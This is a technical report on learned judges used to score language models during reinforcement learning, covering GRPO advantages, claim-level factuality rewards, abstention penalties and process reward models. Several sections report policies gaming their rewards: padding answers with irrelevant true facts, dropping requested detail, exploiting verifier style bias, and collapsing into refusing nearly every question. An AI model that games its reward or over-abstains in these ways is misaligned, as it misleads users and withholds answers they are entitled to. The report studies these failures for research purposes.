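# Learned reward models for factual accuracy, sound reasoning and consistency in language model training

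## What a learned judge does in training

A learned reward model scores text so that a training algorithm can make a language model more likely to produce high-scoring text. Developers use it after pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. A pre-trained model can write a biography or a proof, but the dates may be wrong or the argument may have gaps, and much of the later training aims to correct such errors. One method is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to the same question, each answer gets a score, and the algorithm adjusts the model to write more like the high-scoring ones.

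A short program can score answers to some questions. For 17 × 23, it only has to compare the answer with 391. No such program can grade a page of medical advice, so another trained model has to rate it. Papers call this model a reward model, a verifier, a grader or an evaluator, and this report uses "judge" for all of them. A judge can rate whether a text's claims are true, whether its reasoning holds and whether its statements agree with one another, and the same text can do well on one of these and badly on another.

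### How a score changes a model

The model being trained is called the policy. For any prompt, it assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a fragment of one), and therefore to every complete response. In one training step, the policy samples some responses, called rollouts, the judge scores them, and the algorithm changes the policy's weights. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) writes that change as the direction in which the weights have to move to make a given rollout more probable, multiplied by a number for how good the rollout was. A positive number makes the rollout more probable, and a negative number makes it less probable.

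A learned judge may write a page of criticism before giving a score of 0.7, but in the standard set-up only the score contributes to the reward used to train the policy.

Over many steps the algorithm is looking for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

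The first term is the expected reward, which is the judge's score $r$ for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, averaged over the training prompts $D$ and the policy's own responses. The second is the KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from that of a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the penalty applies. The penalty is used partly to preserve the starting model's useful abilities, and partly because the judge's score is only a proxy for quality and policies learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

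In practice $\beta$ is often small, and sometimes zero. Lambert reports that many adaptations of this training for reasoning tasks switch the penalty off. This practice developed with rewards that a program can check, but it has spread to learned judges too. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues trained policies on the scores of language-model graders with no effective KL penalty in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026).

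A raw score makes a poor multiplier. If all scores lie between 0 and 1, every rollout gets a push upwards, the bad ones merely a smaller push. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline, an estimate of the score to expect on that prompt. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), takes the baseline from an additional neural network that is typically about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which drops that network. GRPO samples a group of rollouts for the same prompt (64 of them in that paper) and uses the group's own average as the baseline. The result for rollout $i$ is its advantage:

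$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Suppose the prompt asks for a short biography of Marie Curie, and the judge scores four rollouts 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.4. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.21, so the advantages are about +1.41, +0.47, −0.94 and −0.94. The update makes the first two biographies more probable, especially the first, and the last two less probable. GRPO also clips the update, which limits how far one batch of rollouts can change a token's probability, and keeps the KL penalty as a separate term instead of mixing it into the scores.

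Every token in a rollout receives the same advantage. If the 0.9 biography puts Curie's birth in 1876 instead of 1867, the wrong date becomes more probable along with the rest of the text. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version for judges that score each step of a solution. A token's advantage is then the sum of the normalized step scores from its own step to the end, so an early error does not count against later tokens.

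Adding 0.1 to all four scores leaves the advantages unchanged, so a judge that is equally lenient with every rollout does no harm. If all four scores are equal, the model learns nothing from the prompt. Dividing by the standard deviation means that in a group with scores of 0.52, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.48, the best rollout gets an advantage of +1.41, the same as the rollout that scored 0.9 above, although a gap of 0.02 between two outputs of a learned judge may well be noise. Lambert describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that omits the division, but it gives less weight to prompts on which only one or two rollouts succeed, and those may be the hard prompts from which the model could learn the most.

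### Where exact checkers stop

An exact checker is a program that decides whether an output is correct without using a learned model. It may compare an answer with a stored one, run code on tests, or, if it is a proof assistant, verify a proof written in a formal language. The reward is usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

Programs that check answers by rule cover only part of mathematics. In *Expanding RL with Verifiable Rewards Across Diverse Domains*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that only 60.3% of the reference answers to mathematics questions from real exams (the answers stored as correct) were single numbers or expressions that a rule could check relatively easily. Across many subjects, the share fell to 45.4%. The reference answers in their school mathematics test set averaged 34 to 54 words, depending on the level, compared with a single word in GSM8K, a popular collection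 of grade-school problems.

A biography has no single right text. *Compute as Teacher* (2025) says that open-ended tasks in general lack programmatic checkers because equally strong answers can be worded in too many ways for rules to cover. A program could compare Curie's dates with a database, but only after a language model had extracted them from the prose and worked out what each one referred to. Medical advice is also hard to check because a good answer depends on what the particular patient said, and its worst mistake can be an omission. A proof assistant cannot check an informal proof, written in ordinary mathematical English, until someone translates it into a formal language. If a model does the translating, the proof assistant certifies only the translation, which may differ from the original argument.

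"Exact" also slightly overstates what these graders check. A test suite can pass a program with bugs its tests don't cover, and an answer matcher ignores the derivation. Su and colleagues explain that the field nevertheless relied on final answers because judging individual steps reliably was still an open problem. Training can also combine exact grading with a learned judge. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a deterministic function for some criteria, such as whether the response contains a particular option letter or time of day, and a learned judge with a reference text for criteria that require understanding language.

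### Forms of judge

| Form | What goes in | What comes out | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar preference model | Prompt and one response | One number | Normally none |
| Classifier | Prompt and response, whole or in steps | A probability or label, for the whole or for each step | Usually none |
| Generative judge | Instructions, prompt, one or more responses | A written critique, then a score or a choice | With or without |
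| Rubric grader | Prompt, response, list of criteria | A verdict on each criterion, combined into one score | Often at second hand, through the rubric |
| Pipeline of models | Prompt, response, whatever the parts generate or fetch | One score computed from intermediate verdicts | Depends on the parts |

The classic learned judge is the scalar preference model, a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal representation of the text into one number, the score. It learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, each labelled with the rater's preference. Training normally assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which a rater prefers response A to response B with probability $\sigma(r_A - r_B)$, where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. A response that scores 1 point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that scores 2 points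 higher has an 88% chance. Only differences between scores matter, so the scale has no fixed zero. Factual accuracy affects the score only through the raters' preferences. If raters could not tell that a date was wrong, neither the data nor the score will reflect the error.

A classifier learns from labels on single responses. In an outcome reward model, the label marks whether the final answer was correct, and the model learns to predict that label at every token of the solution. Lambert points out that reasoning errors play no part in this training. A process reward model (PRM) is trained on labels at the end of each step, typically correct, neutral or incorrect. Other classifiers take two texts, such as an encyclopedia passage and a claim, and estimate whether the first entails the second, meaning that the second must be true if the first is.

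A generative judge is a language model that writes out an assessment and ends with a verdict. In *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) define its input as an evaluation protocol, a question and a set of responses, and its output as a critique and a judgment. The protocol specifies whether the judge should pick the better of two responses, find the faulty step, rate a single response, or decide whether an answer is correct, with or without a reference. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) have the judge write a critique that contains a whole-number score from 1 to 10 for each response. Unlike a scalar model, which would return the same number each time, the judge can give different scores on different runs because its critique is randomly sampled. They add up the scores from several runs to get a finer scale.

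A reference answer makes the job much easier, because the judge only has to decide whether the response gives the same answer as the reference. When Su and colleagues supplied expert-written references, two quite different models, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and GPT-4o, agreed almost perfectly on which responses were correct, with a Cohen's kappa above 0.86 (1 would be complete agreement), though this doesn't prove that either was right. Su and colleagues' judge receives the question, the reference and only the last line of the response, and outputs 0 or 1 or, in a softer version, the probability of a 1. Where no reference exists, the judge could write its own first. Xu and colleagues decided against this because a wrong reference can badly mislead the judge and because writing an answer is usually harder than checking one.

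A rubric grader breaks the verdict into parts. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), by Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, each prompt comes with 7 to 20 criteria, and the reward is

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j},$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it does not, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight. They set the weights at 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for a pitfall, which they word positively ("avoids misinformation"). Take a rubric with one criterion of each kind. A response that misses only the optional point scores 2.6/2.9, or 0.90. A response that misses only the pitfall scores 2.0/2.9, or 0.69. With a single criterion that a program can test, the formula collapses into an exact checker.

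Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole list of criteria and asking for one overall rating. Plesner and colleagues allow negative weights for bad behaviour and divide the score by the sum of the positive weights. A language model usually writes the criteria, and it helps to give that model a reference answer. Policies that Gunjal and colleagues trained on rubrics written with references scored 35.9% on a held-out part of HealthBench, a benchmark of clinical conversations, compared with 32.0% for policies trained on rubrics written without them.

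When a model writes the rubric during scoring, the judge becomes a pipeline. In *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026), one model generates criteria for the prompt, a second scores each criterion 0 or 1 with a reason, and a weighted average of the scores gives the reward. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) adds tools for gathering evidence, so the judge need not rely on the response alone. Errors in one step carry into the next, so if the model writing the rubric omits a criterion, the scoring model does not check the response against it.

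### Truth, validity and consistency

Gunjal and colleagues list factual accuracy and logical coherence as separate dimensions of a rubric, and they are right to. Consider this argument: "All birds fly; penguins are birds; so penguins fly." The reasoning is valid, because the two premises entail the conclusion. The text is consistent as well, since no statement in it contradicts another. But the first premise is false, and so is the conclusion. A judge that checks only whether each step follows from the ones before it should give this full marks. (Logicians reserve "sound" for a valid argument with true premises, so the penguin argument is valid but unsound.)

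The opposite case is a correct answer from a wrong derivation. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by cancelling the sixes gets 1/4, which happens to be right. An answer matcher gives this full reward, and so would a judge that is given only the last line. GRPO would then make the invalid cancellation more probable along with the answer.

Consistency is a relation among statements. If a response describes a drug as safe in pregnancy in its first paragraph and warns pregnant patients not to take it in the last, the two statements cannot both be true of the same patient. A judge with no medical knowledge can detect this contradiction but cannot tell which statement is wrong. A response can also be consistent and still be wrong, if it repeats the same false claim throughout. A judge can also compare separate responses, such as a policy's answers to different wordings of the same question.

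The properties therefore require different inputs. A judge needs the statements to compare when it checks consistency. To check validity, it needs the premises and the steps, some of which an informal proof may omit. To check factual accuracy, it needs information from outside the response, which can come from a reference answer, a retrieved document, or facts the judge learned in training.

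## Scoring factual accuracy

A long answer usually mixes true and false statements, and a rating of its overall quality does little to distinguish them. When Chen, Asai and colleagues (*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, 2025) trained a policy on another language model's 0-to-10 rating of its answers, the share of false claims in its long answers rose from 61.9% to 65.4%. Judges of factual accuracy therefore compare the text with outside evidence, and most do so one claim at a time.

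### From a response to a count

Summaries are the easy case because the source document provides the evidence. An entailment classifier reads the document and the summary and estimates the probability that the document entails the summary. That probability can be used directly as the reward. A request for a biography of Marie Curie comes with no document, so the judge has to find one. A biography may also contain thirty separate statements, and a single verdict on all of them gives little information about which ones are wrong.

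FActScore, a method from 2023, deals with both problems, and its successors follow the same basic steps. It splits a biography into atomic facts, statements containing one piece of information each. It then retrieves evidence from Wikipedia, and a language model classifies each fact as supported or unsupported. "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw in 1876, won two Nobel Prizes" contains three atomic facts. Wikipedia supports the birthplace and the prizes but gives 1867 as the year, so the factual precision is 2/3.

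FActScore's extraction step works only for biographies. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) describes two methods from 2024 that go further. SAFE covers other subjects and adds two stages before claims are checked. One rewrites vague references, so that "she won again in 1911" names Curie and the prize, and the other discards claims irrelevant to the question. VeriScore drops both stages. It extracts only claims that evidence could settle, which leaves out advice and opinion, and it uses the neighbouring sentences to resolve pronouns during extraction. VeriScore's developers objected that SAFE's relevance check also discarded many verifiable claims.

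All three methods count the total number of claims, $T$, and the number that the evidence supports, $F$. Precision is $F/T$, so a response can reach a precision of 1 with a single safe claim. Evaluators therefore often add a recall term, $\min(1, F/K)$, where $K$ is the number of supported claims they expect from a full answer. The harmonic mean of precision and recall is called F1@K. With $K = 20$, a biography with 5 supported claims out of 5 scores 0.40, and one with 40 out of 50 scores 0.89. The choice of $K$ is somewhat arbitrary, and Amatya and colleagues found that changing it could shift the scores of identical responses by more than 0.1.

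### Errors at each stage

Claim extraction is not very repeatable. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same responses, the two runs produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. Scores also depend on how the metric treats responses with no claims. FAITH, one of the policies they compared, had learned to answer in a word or so. Its precision on general factual questions was 0.10 when responses without claims counted as zero and 0.78 when they were excluded.

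The verdict on a claim then depends on which source the judge checks. Amatya and colleagues re-checked biography claims against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results. For the methods that produced long answers, precision fell by about twenty points, and the ranking of the methods changed. The article passages supported only two fifths of the claims that the web search results had supported. If the search finds no support for a true claim, VeriScore gives it the same label as a false one.

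To measure the accuracy of the final check, two of the researchers independently labelled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's judgments. VeriScore agreed with their consensus on 84% of the claims, which is reasonable given that the two people agreed with each other on only 78%. However, where both people agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. A reward based on these judgments would seldom favour an unsupported claim but would often miss a supported one. The supported claims it misses are probably obscure ones for which searches return little evidence, so a policy might learn to leave them out.

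VeriScore also dropped SAFE's relevance check, which let irrelevant claims back in. When Amatya and colleagues added a relevance filter, precision fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on general questions. These drops are upper limits on the effect of irrelevant claims, because only 55% of the claims the filter removed were irrelevant.

The choice of judge can change the labels even for short answers that have a stored reference answer. When Amatya and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with gpt-oss-120b as the judge, up to a third of the labels changed on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

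### A reward built from the counts

The first training methods based on these counts worked offline. They ranked stored responses by precision and taught the policy to prefer the better one of each pair, usually with direct preference optimization (DPO). For online reinforcement learning, the judge has to score fresh rollouts at every step, and the original VeriScore took minutes per response. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, mostly researchers at Meta, cut this to under five seconds and used the following reward:

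$$r = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{preferred to the reference response}].$$

The first term is precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The second rewards detail, with a logarithm so that each additional fact adds less than the one before. The third adds $\mu$ if a language-model judge prefers the response to the untrained model's response to the same question. A response scores −1 if it doesn't follow the required format of reasoning first and then the answer.

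Of the two biographies, the short one, with 5 true claims out of 5, scores 5/6, or 0.83, on the first term. The long one, with 40 out of 50, scores 40/51, or 0.78. Precision alone therefore favours the short biography, although the long one contains eight times as many true claims. With an illustrative $\lambda$ of 0.1, the detail term adds 0.18 to the short biography's score and 0.37 to the long one's, for totals of 1.01 and 1.16. The long biography scores higher only if $\lambda$ is above about 0.026. The main model in the paper used $\lambda = 0$ and $\mu = 0.1$, so any reward for the longer biography had to come from the preference judge.

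Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found that policies took two shortcuts. Some wrote shorter, less detailed answers, because one correct fact is much easier to produce than fifty. Others gave true facts that did not answer the question. When asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", one model replied that he was an immigration attorney, offered to explain immigration law instead, and then listed many correct facts about it.

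This padding raises the expected score because adding a claim that has probability $q$ of passing the check increases the expected value of $F/(T+1)$ whenever $q$ is greater than the current value of $F/(T+1)$. A response that scores 0.70 therefore gains from any added statement with a better than 70% chance of passing, and a textbook fact about immigration law will nearly always pass. By the same inequality, the policy gains by deleting any statement with less than a 70% chance, even if the user asked about it.

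The researchers tested the parts of the reward separately on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table gives averages over six benchmarks of long factual answers. The win rate is the share of prompts on which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's.

| Terms in the reward | λ | μ | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
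| Untrained model | – | – | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision, detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision, preference | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| All three | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

In this experiment, training on precision alone increased the number of supported claims, so the answers did not become less detailed, but the win rate fell. Adding the detail term raised both precision and detail, because easy, general statements improve both. The preference term lowered precision by 1.6 points and brought the win rate back above 50%. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the padding returned.

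The main model gained 23.1 points in precision and made 23% more supported claims. On the hard tier of Factory, a benchmark of difficult, human-verified questions, its precision rose from 22.2% to 54.8%, but its win rate was only 47.1%. DPO reached nearly the same average precision, 67.8%, with a win rate of 37.8%. The DPO pairs were ranked on precision, and only the online reward had a preference term, so these results do not show that online training is better at keeping answers helpful.

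The evaluation used different models from the training reward, but both ran the VeriScore procedure and may share its weaknesses, and no humans checked the results. An independent replication attempt by Amatya and colleagues was too small to be conclusive. They ran 400 training steps, 11% of the published number, and updated only a small set of added weights. Precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on general questions, but the number of supported claims fell. Accuracy on TruthfulQA fell from 41.6% to 23.6% during the initial supervised training, and then to 23.1% after reinforcement learning.

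Amatya and colleagues also found supported but irrelevant claims in 36% of the biographies from this run, and described the reward as open to hacking. The reward rose with the number of such claims. But every method in their comparison that produced long answers had such claims in 36% to 46% of its biographies, so the run doesn't show that this reward made them more common. None of the five methods they compared did substantially better than the untrained model on a common set of tests, but they trained each method only once and mostly on a reduced budget.

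Repetition can inflate the counts too. If 2 of 10 claims are false, restating each of the 8 true ones lowers the error rate from 20% to 11% without adding any information. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report on a medical language model, describes a reward that groups claims with the same meaning and checks one claim from each group. The reward also ties the size of the factuality penalty to the score on the medical task.

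### One verdict for the whole response

Chen, Asai and colleagues replaced counting with a binary retrieval-augmented reward, which is 1 if a verifier finds no contradiction between the response and the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. Before training, they collected up to ten web pages for each prompt and discarded prompts with fewer than three. During training, a search program picks the eight passages closest to the response, and the language model Qwen3-32B checks the whole response against them.

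The biography with 5 true claims out of 5 scores 1, while the one with 40 out of 50 scores 0 if the documents contradict any of its 10 false claims. This reward strongly favours short responses. If each claim has an independent 90% chance of being true, a response with 5 claims is free of errors 59% of the time, and one with 20 claims only 12% of the time. On a difficult prompt, every rollout may contain an error, so all the scores are 0 and GRPO gets no learning signal from that prompt.

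The measured results are nevertheless good. For Qwen3-8B, the share of false claims in long answers fell from 61.9% to 37.5%, averaged over biographies and questions about other real-world entities. The fall from 76.2% to 45.8% given in the paper's introduction is for biographies alone. On short questions, the rate of wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8% on PopQA, which asks about entities of varying popularity, and from 50.0% to 28.3% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The abstract reports "44.4% and 21.7% fewer incorrect answers", but these are percentage points. The relative reductions are about 62% and 43%.

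Much of the improvement came from making fewer claims. The average biography went from 30.0 claims to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. On PopQA, the trained model declined to answer 55.2% of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. When the prompt required a best guess, its accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training, so training had not erased the facts the model had already learned.

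General ability also changed little. The average over ten other benchmarks rose from 61.6 to 62.2, while the score on AlpacaEval, in which a language model compares open-ended answers, fell from 54.7 to 53.9. A policy trained on VeriScore did almost as well on long-form accuracy, with 40.6% false claims, but its AlpacaEval score fell to 42.2. Chen, Asai and colleagues conclude that graded rewards are easier to exploit than binary ones. However, they describe no detail or preference term in their VeriScore reward. The Meta policies also lost on helpfulness without the preference term, so the comparison may show only that precision by itself is a poor reward.

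In other tests, converting VeriScore to a pass or fail at 0.5 still hurt general quality. So did a 0-to-10 factuality rating from the same verifier, because the policy exploited the verifier's bias toward certain styles. Counting only contradicted claims as errors led the policy to write correct but less relevant statements. The benefit seems to come from combining a pass-or-fail score with a verdict on the whole response.

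An unhelpful response can still earn full reward. "I don't know" does, because it contradicts nothing. So does a false claim that the documents don't address, because the verifier is instructed to give a 1 to information that the documents neither contain nor contradict. Such claims may be fairly common, because the researchers searched for pages using an existing answer to each prompt, and the policy may write about something else.

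The KL penalty explains why the policy does not simply refuse everything. In theory, the policy that maximizes the reward minus the penalty is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The optimal policy multiplies the probability of every response with a reward of 1 by the same factor, so these responses keep their relative odds from the reference model. Suppose the reference model answers a question correctly in 60 samples out of 100, wrongly in 38, and abstains in 2. With the wrong answers removed, the optimal policy is correct 97% of the time and abstains 3% of the time. If the reference model is instead correct once, wrong 95 times and abstains 4 times, the optimal policy abstains 80% of the time, so in both cases it behaves roughly as one would want.

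Real training only approximates this optimum. In one test with $\beta = 0.001$, the policy drifted towards short, uninformative answers and its AlpacaEval score fell, while with $\beta = 0.003$ it stayed informative. The penalty is less effective against undetected false claims. These also keep their old odds relative to correct answers, so the penalty discourages the policy from making more of them but does not remove them. The evaluation did not have this gap, because it checked whether evidence supported each claim, not just whether evidence contradicted it.

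Chen, Asai and colleagues' other safeguard was to stop training if the score on any benchmark of general ability fell by more than 10%. This detects a policy that has begun to refuse or shorten everything, but not a false claim that the documents don't cover. The good results on those benchmarks are also partly due to the stopping rule, which used the same tests.

In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) later compared policies trained on a VeriScore reward and on the binary reward, and found little difference in F1 over five benchmarks. Qwen3-8B went from 65.6 to 65.2 with VeriScore and to 65.8 with the binary reward. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 61.5 to about 68 with either one. On biographies, Qwen3-8B stayed at 40 with both. Chen, Asai and colleagues had found that the same model made three quarters fewer false claims on biographies and kept its true ones, which should have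 raised F1 considerably. The choice of metric therefore doesn't explain the disagreement, and differences in the training set-up are a more likely cause.

Luo and colleagues got better results with VeriScore by using it to prepare training data. They used it to label each step of a model's reasoning as reliable or unreliable, and GPT-5 rewrote the final answers to remove or soften claims that depended on the unreliable steps. Supervised training on these examples raised Qwen3-8B's VeriScore result to 69.1. Some of that gain may reflect biases in VeriScore, since it was used for both the labels and the final measurement.

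### Scoring each sentence

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, proposed factuality-aware step-wise policy optimization (FSPO), which can make a false sentence less probable even when the response containing it scores well. A verifier compares each sentence of the reasoning with passages from Wikipedia and scores it 1 if the passages entail it, −1 if they contradict it, and 0 otherwise. Filler such as "Wait" gets 0. The reward for the whole response is the average of the sentence scores, plus 1 if the final answer is correct.

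FSPO then adjusts the advantage within each response. If a rollout has an advantage of +1.41, the tokens of any sentence that contradicts the evidence get −1.41 instead. If a rollout has an advantage of −0.94, the tokens of any sentence entailed by the evidence get +0.94. This makes sound steps in failed attempts more probable and false steps in successful ones less probable. But it also rewards true statements that don't help answer the question.

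Li and Ng trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 questions that require facts from several articles and 8,000 mathematics problems. Its share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA rose from 38.2% to 58.4%. Its accuracy rose from 48.0% to 83.0% on HaluEval-QA, where the model picks the factually correct one of two answers, and from 65.2% to 89.5% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. These figures compare the model before and after training, so they include any gains that ordinary reinforcement learning would have produced. A comparison with plain GRPO on the same data isolates the effect of the sentence scores, and FSPO scored higher on both mathematics and HaluEval-QA. Training on 4,000 or 8,000 factual questions gave weaker results on HaluEval-QA than training on 2,000.

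A wrong verdict on a sentence now flips the direction of its update, so the verifier's reliability matters more. In *FARCA*, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2026) therefore weight each verdict by how much it depends on the key piece of evidence. A verdict that would be much the same without that evidence counts for less, because the verifier was probably not relying on it. They report better factuality on several benchmarks with no loss of general reasoning.

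### When to abstain

Ordinary grading gives a correct answer 1 point and everything else 0. A model that is 10% sure of Curie's birth year can expect 0.1 points from a guess and nothing from "I don't know", so it should always guess. Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that this is one reason why language models state falsehoods with confidence, and they recommended penalizing errors. If a correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-t/(1-t)$, a model with probability $p$ of being right expects

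$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive exactly when $p > t$. For $t = 0.75$ the penalty is 3 points, and for $t = 0.9$ it is 9.

More generally, if the rewards for a correct answer, an abstention and a wrong answer are $c$, $a$ and $w$, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the probability of being correct, $p$, exceeds $(a-w)/(c-w)$. This threshold can be used to compare training rewards. *TruthRL* (2025) uses rewards of 1, 0 and −1. KnowRL, one of the methods that Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce, uses 2, 1 and −1 for the answer and adds separate terms for format and factual reasoning.

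| Reward | Correct | Abstain | Wrong | Answering pays when *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong grading | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *TruthRL* | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.50 |
| KnowRL, answer term only | 2 | 1 | −1 | 0.67 |
| Penalty *t*/(1−*t*) with *t* = 0.75 | 1 | 0 | −3 | 0.75 |
| Binary retrieval-augmented reward | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 (never) |

The last row assumes that the documents are enough to identify every wrong answer. Under that reward alone, a model that is 99% sure of its answer would still get a higher expected reward by abstaining, so the binary reward depends heavily on the KL penalty.

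In the *TruthRL* experiments, models trained with right-or-wrong rewards quickly stopped abstaining almost entirely, while those trained with the three-level reward continued to abstain. But a model trained with a fixed penalty has only one balance between accuracy and willingness to answer. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) proposes training for stated confidence targets instead, so that one model can serve users who want different balances.

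With GRPO, the threshold $t$ has an effect only in groups where some rollout is correct, because GRPO normalizes rewards within each group. Suppose seven of eight rollouts on a hard question are wrong and one abstains. With rewards of −1 and 0, the abstention gets an advantage of +2.65 and each wrong answer gets −0.38. Changing the penalty from 1 to 9 leaves these advantages unchanged, since dividing by the standard deviation cancels the difference. When no rollout is correct, GRPO therefore pushes towards abstention equally strongly, however small the penalty. *KARL* (2026) reports that three-level rewards can cause so much abstention early in training that the policy never recovers. Once all eight rollouts abstain, their advantages are all zero, so the reward no longer pushes the policy to try answering.

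A KL penalty may not correct such a policy, because abstention can also stop the penalty from pulling the policy back towards the reference model, as *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) argues. The paper presents this as a caveat to the scoring that Kalai and colleagues recommend. Its proposed fix resembles earlier work that scored both the model's answer and its stated confidence. *TIAR* (2026) bases the reward for abstaining on how often the policy succeeds on the question. Abstention earns 1 when every attempt fails, 0 when half succeed and −1 when all succeed.

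Amatya and colleagues observed the collapse when training with KnowRL. Four of their runs ended with the model refusing 97% to 100% of questions, while a run with the published learning rate and an initial stage of supervised training kept refusals near 0.2%. The model released by KnowRL's developers shows that a score can be misleading when it ignores abstention. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, its accuracy on the questions it tried to answer rose from 2.0% to 5.7%. But its refusals rose from 10% to 93%, and its correct answers fell from nine to two out of 500.

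In a long answer, the model must choose whether to include each claim. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) scores each claim 1 if it is correct and 0 if not, subtracts a fixed penalty $\epsilon$ from each score, and adds up the results. Including a claim then raises the expected score when its chance of being correct exceeds $\epsilon$, so $\epsilon$ acts as the threshold $t$. Unlike the threshold from the precision term, $\epsilon$ does not depend on the rest of the response. Easy true statements still raise the total, so the whole response scores −1 if it fails a separate check of relevance, verifiability or faithfulness.

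Unlike these rewards, the one in *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) uses a rubric for each question that lists what the answer should contain. The rubric is based on the question and, where available, a reference answer or source document. If the rubric for a biography of Curie includes "names both of her Nobel Prizes", an answer that leaves one out loses points even if every claim it makes is true.

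## Scoring reasoning step by step

A grader that checks only the final answer gives full marks to a pupil who simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by cancelling the sixes. Language models also reach correct answers through wrong steps, and they do it more often on harder problems. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had mathematicians look for the first mistake in 3,400 solutions from language models. Among solutions with a correct final answer, 3.5% contained a wrong step on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems. The share was 18.8% on MATH, a set of competition problems, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. The last two sets both include Olympiad-level problems.

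Training on final answers alone can lower the share of correct responses that contain flawed reasoning. In *Beyond Correctness* (2025), this share fell from about 26% before reinforcement learning to 8% after GRPO with final-answer rewards. It fell to 6% when step scores also helped select the rollouts for training.

Those scores come from a process reward model, or PRM. A program first splits the solution into steps, usually at blank lines. The PRM then processes the problem and the solution from left to right and outputs a score, typically between 0 and 1, at the last token of each step. The score for step 3 therefore depends only on the problem and steps 1 to 3. A generative PRM instead writes a verdict on each step, sometimes after an explanation.

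### Two meanings of a step score

A step score can estimate either of two probabilities. One is the probability that the step is correct,

$$c_t = P(\text{step } t \text{ is correct} \mid x, s_1, \dots, s_t),$$

where $x$ is the problem and $s_1, \dots, s_t$ are the steps so far. The other is the probability that a solution continued from this point will end in the right answer,

$$v_t = P(\text{final answer is correct} \mid x, s_1, \dots, s_t).$$

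Whether a PRM learns $c_t$ or $v_t$ depends on its training labels. Human labelers mark whether each step is right, so a PRM trained on their labels learns $c_t$. A cheaper method has a language model complete the solution $N$ times from step $t$ and counts the $M$ completions that reach the known answer. A PRM trained on the ratio $M/N$, which *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes as the standard estimate, learns $v_t$.

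After the invalid cancellation in 16/64, $c_t$ is 0 and $v_t$ is close to 1, since almost any continuation will give 1/4. A wrong step can also have a high $v_t$ because the completing model corrects the error, ignores the faulty line, or guesses the answer. On hard problems, a correct opening step has a low $v_t$ if the completing model usually makes a mistake later.

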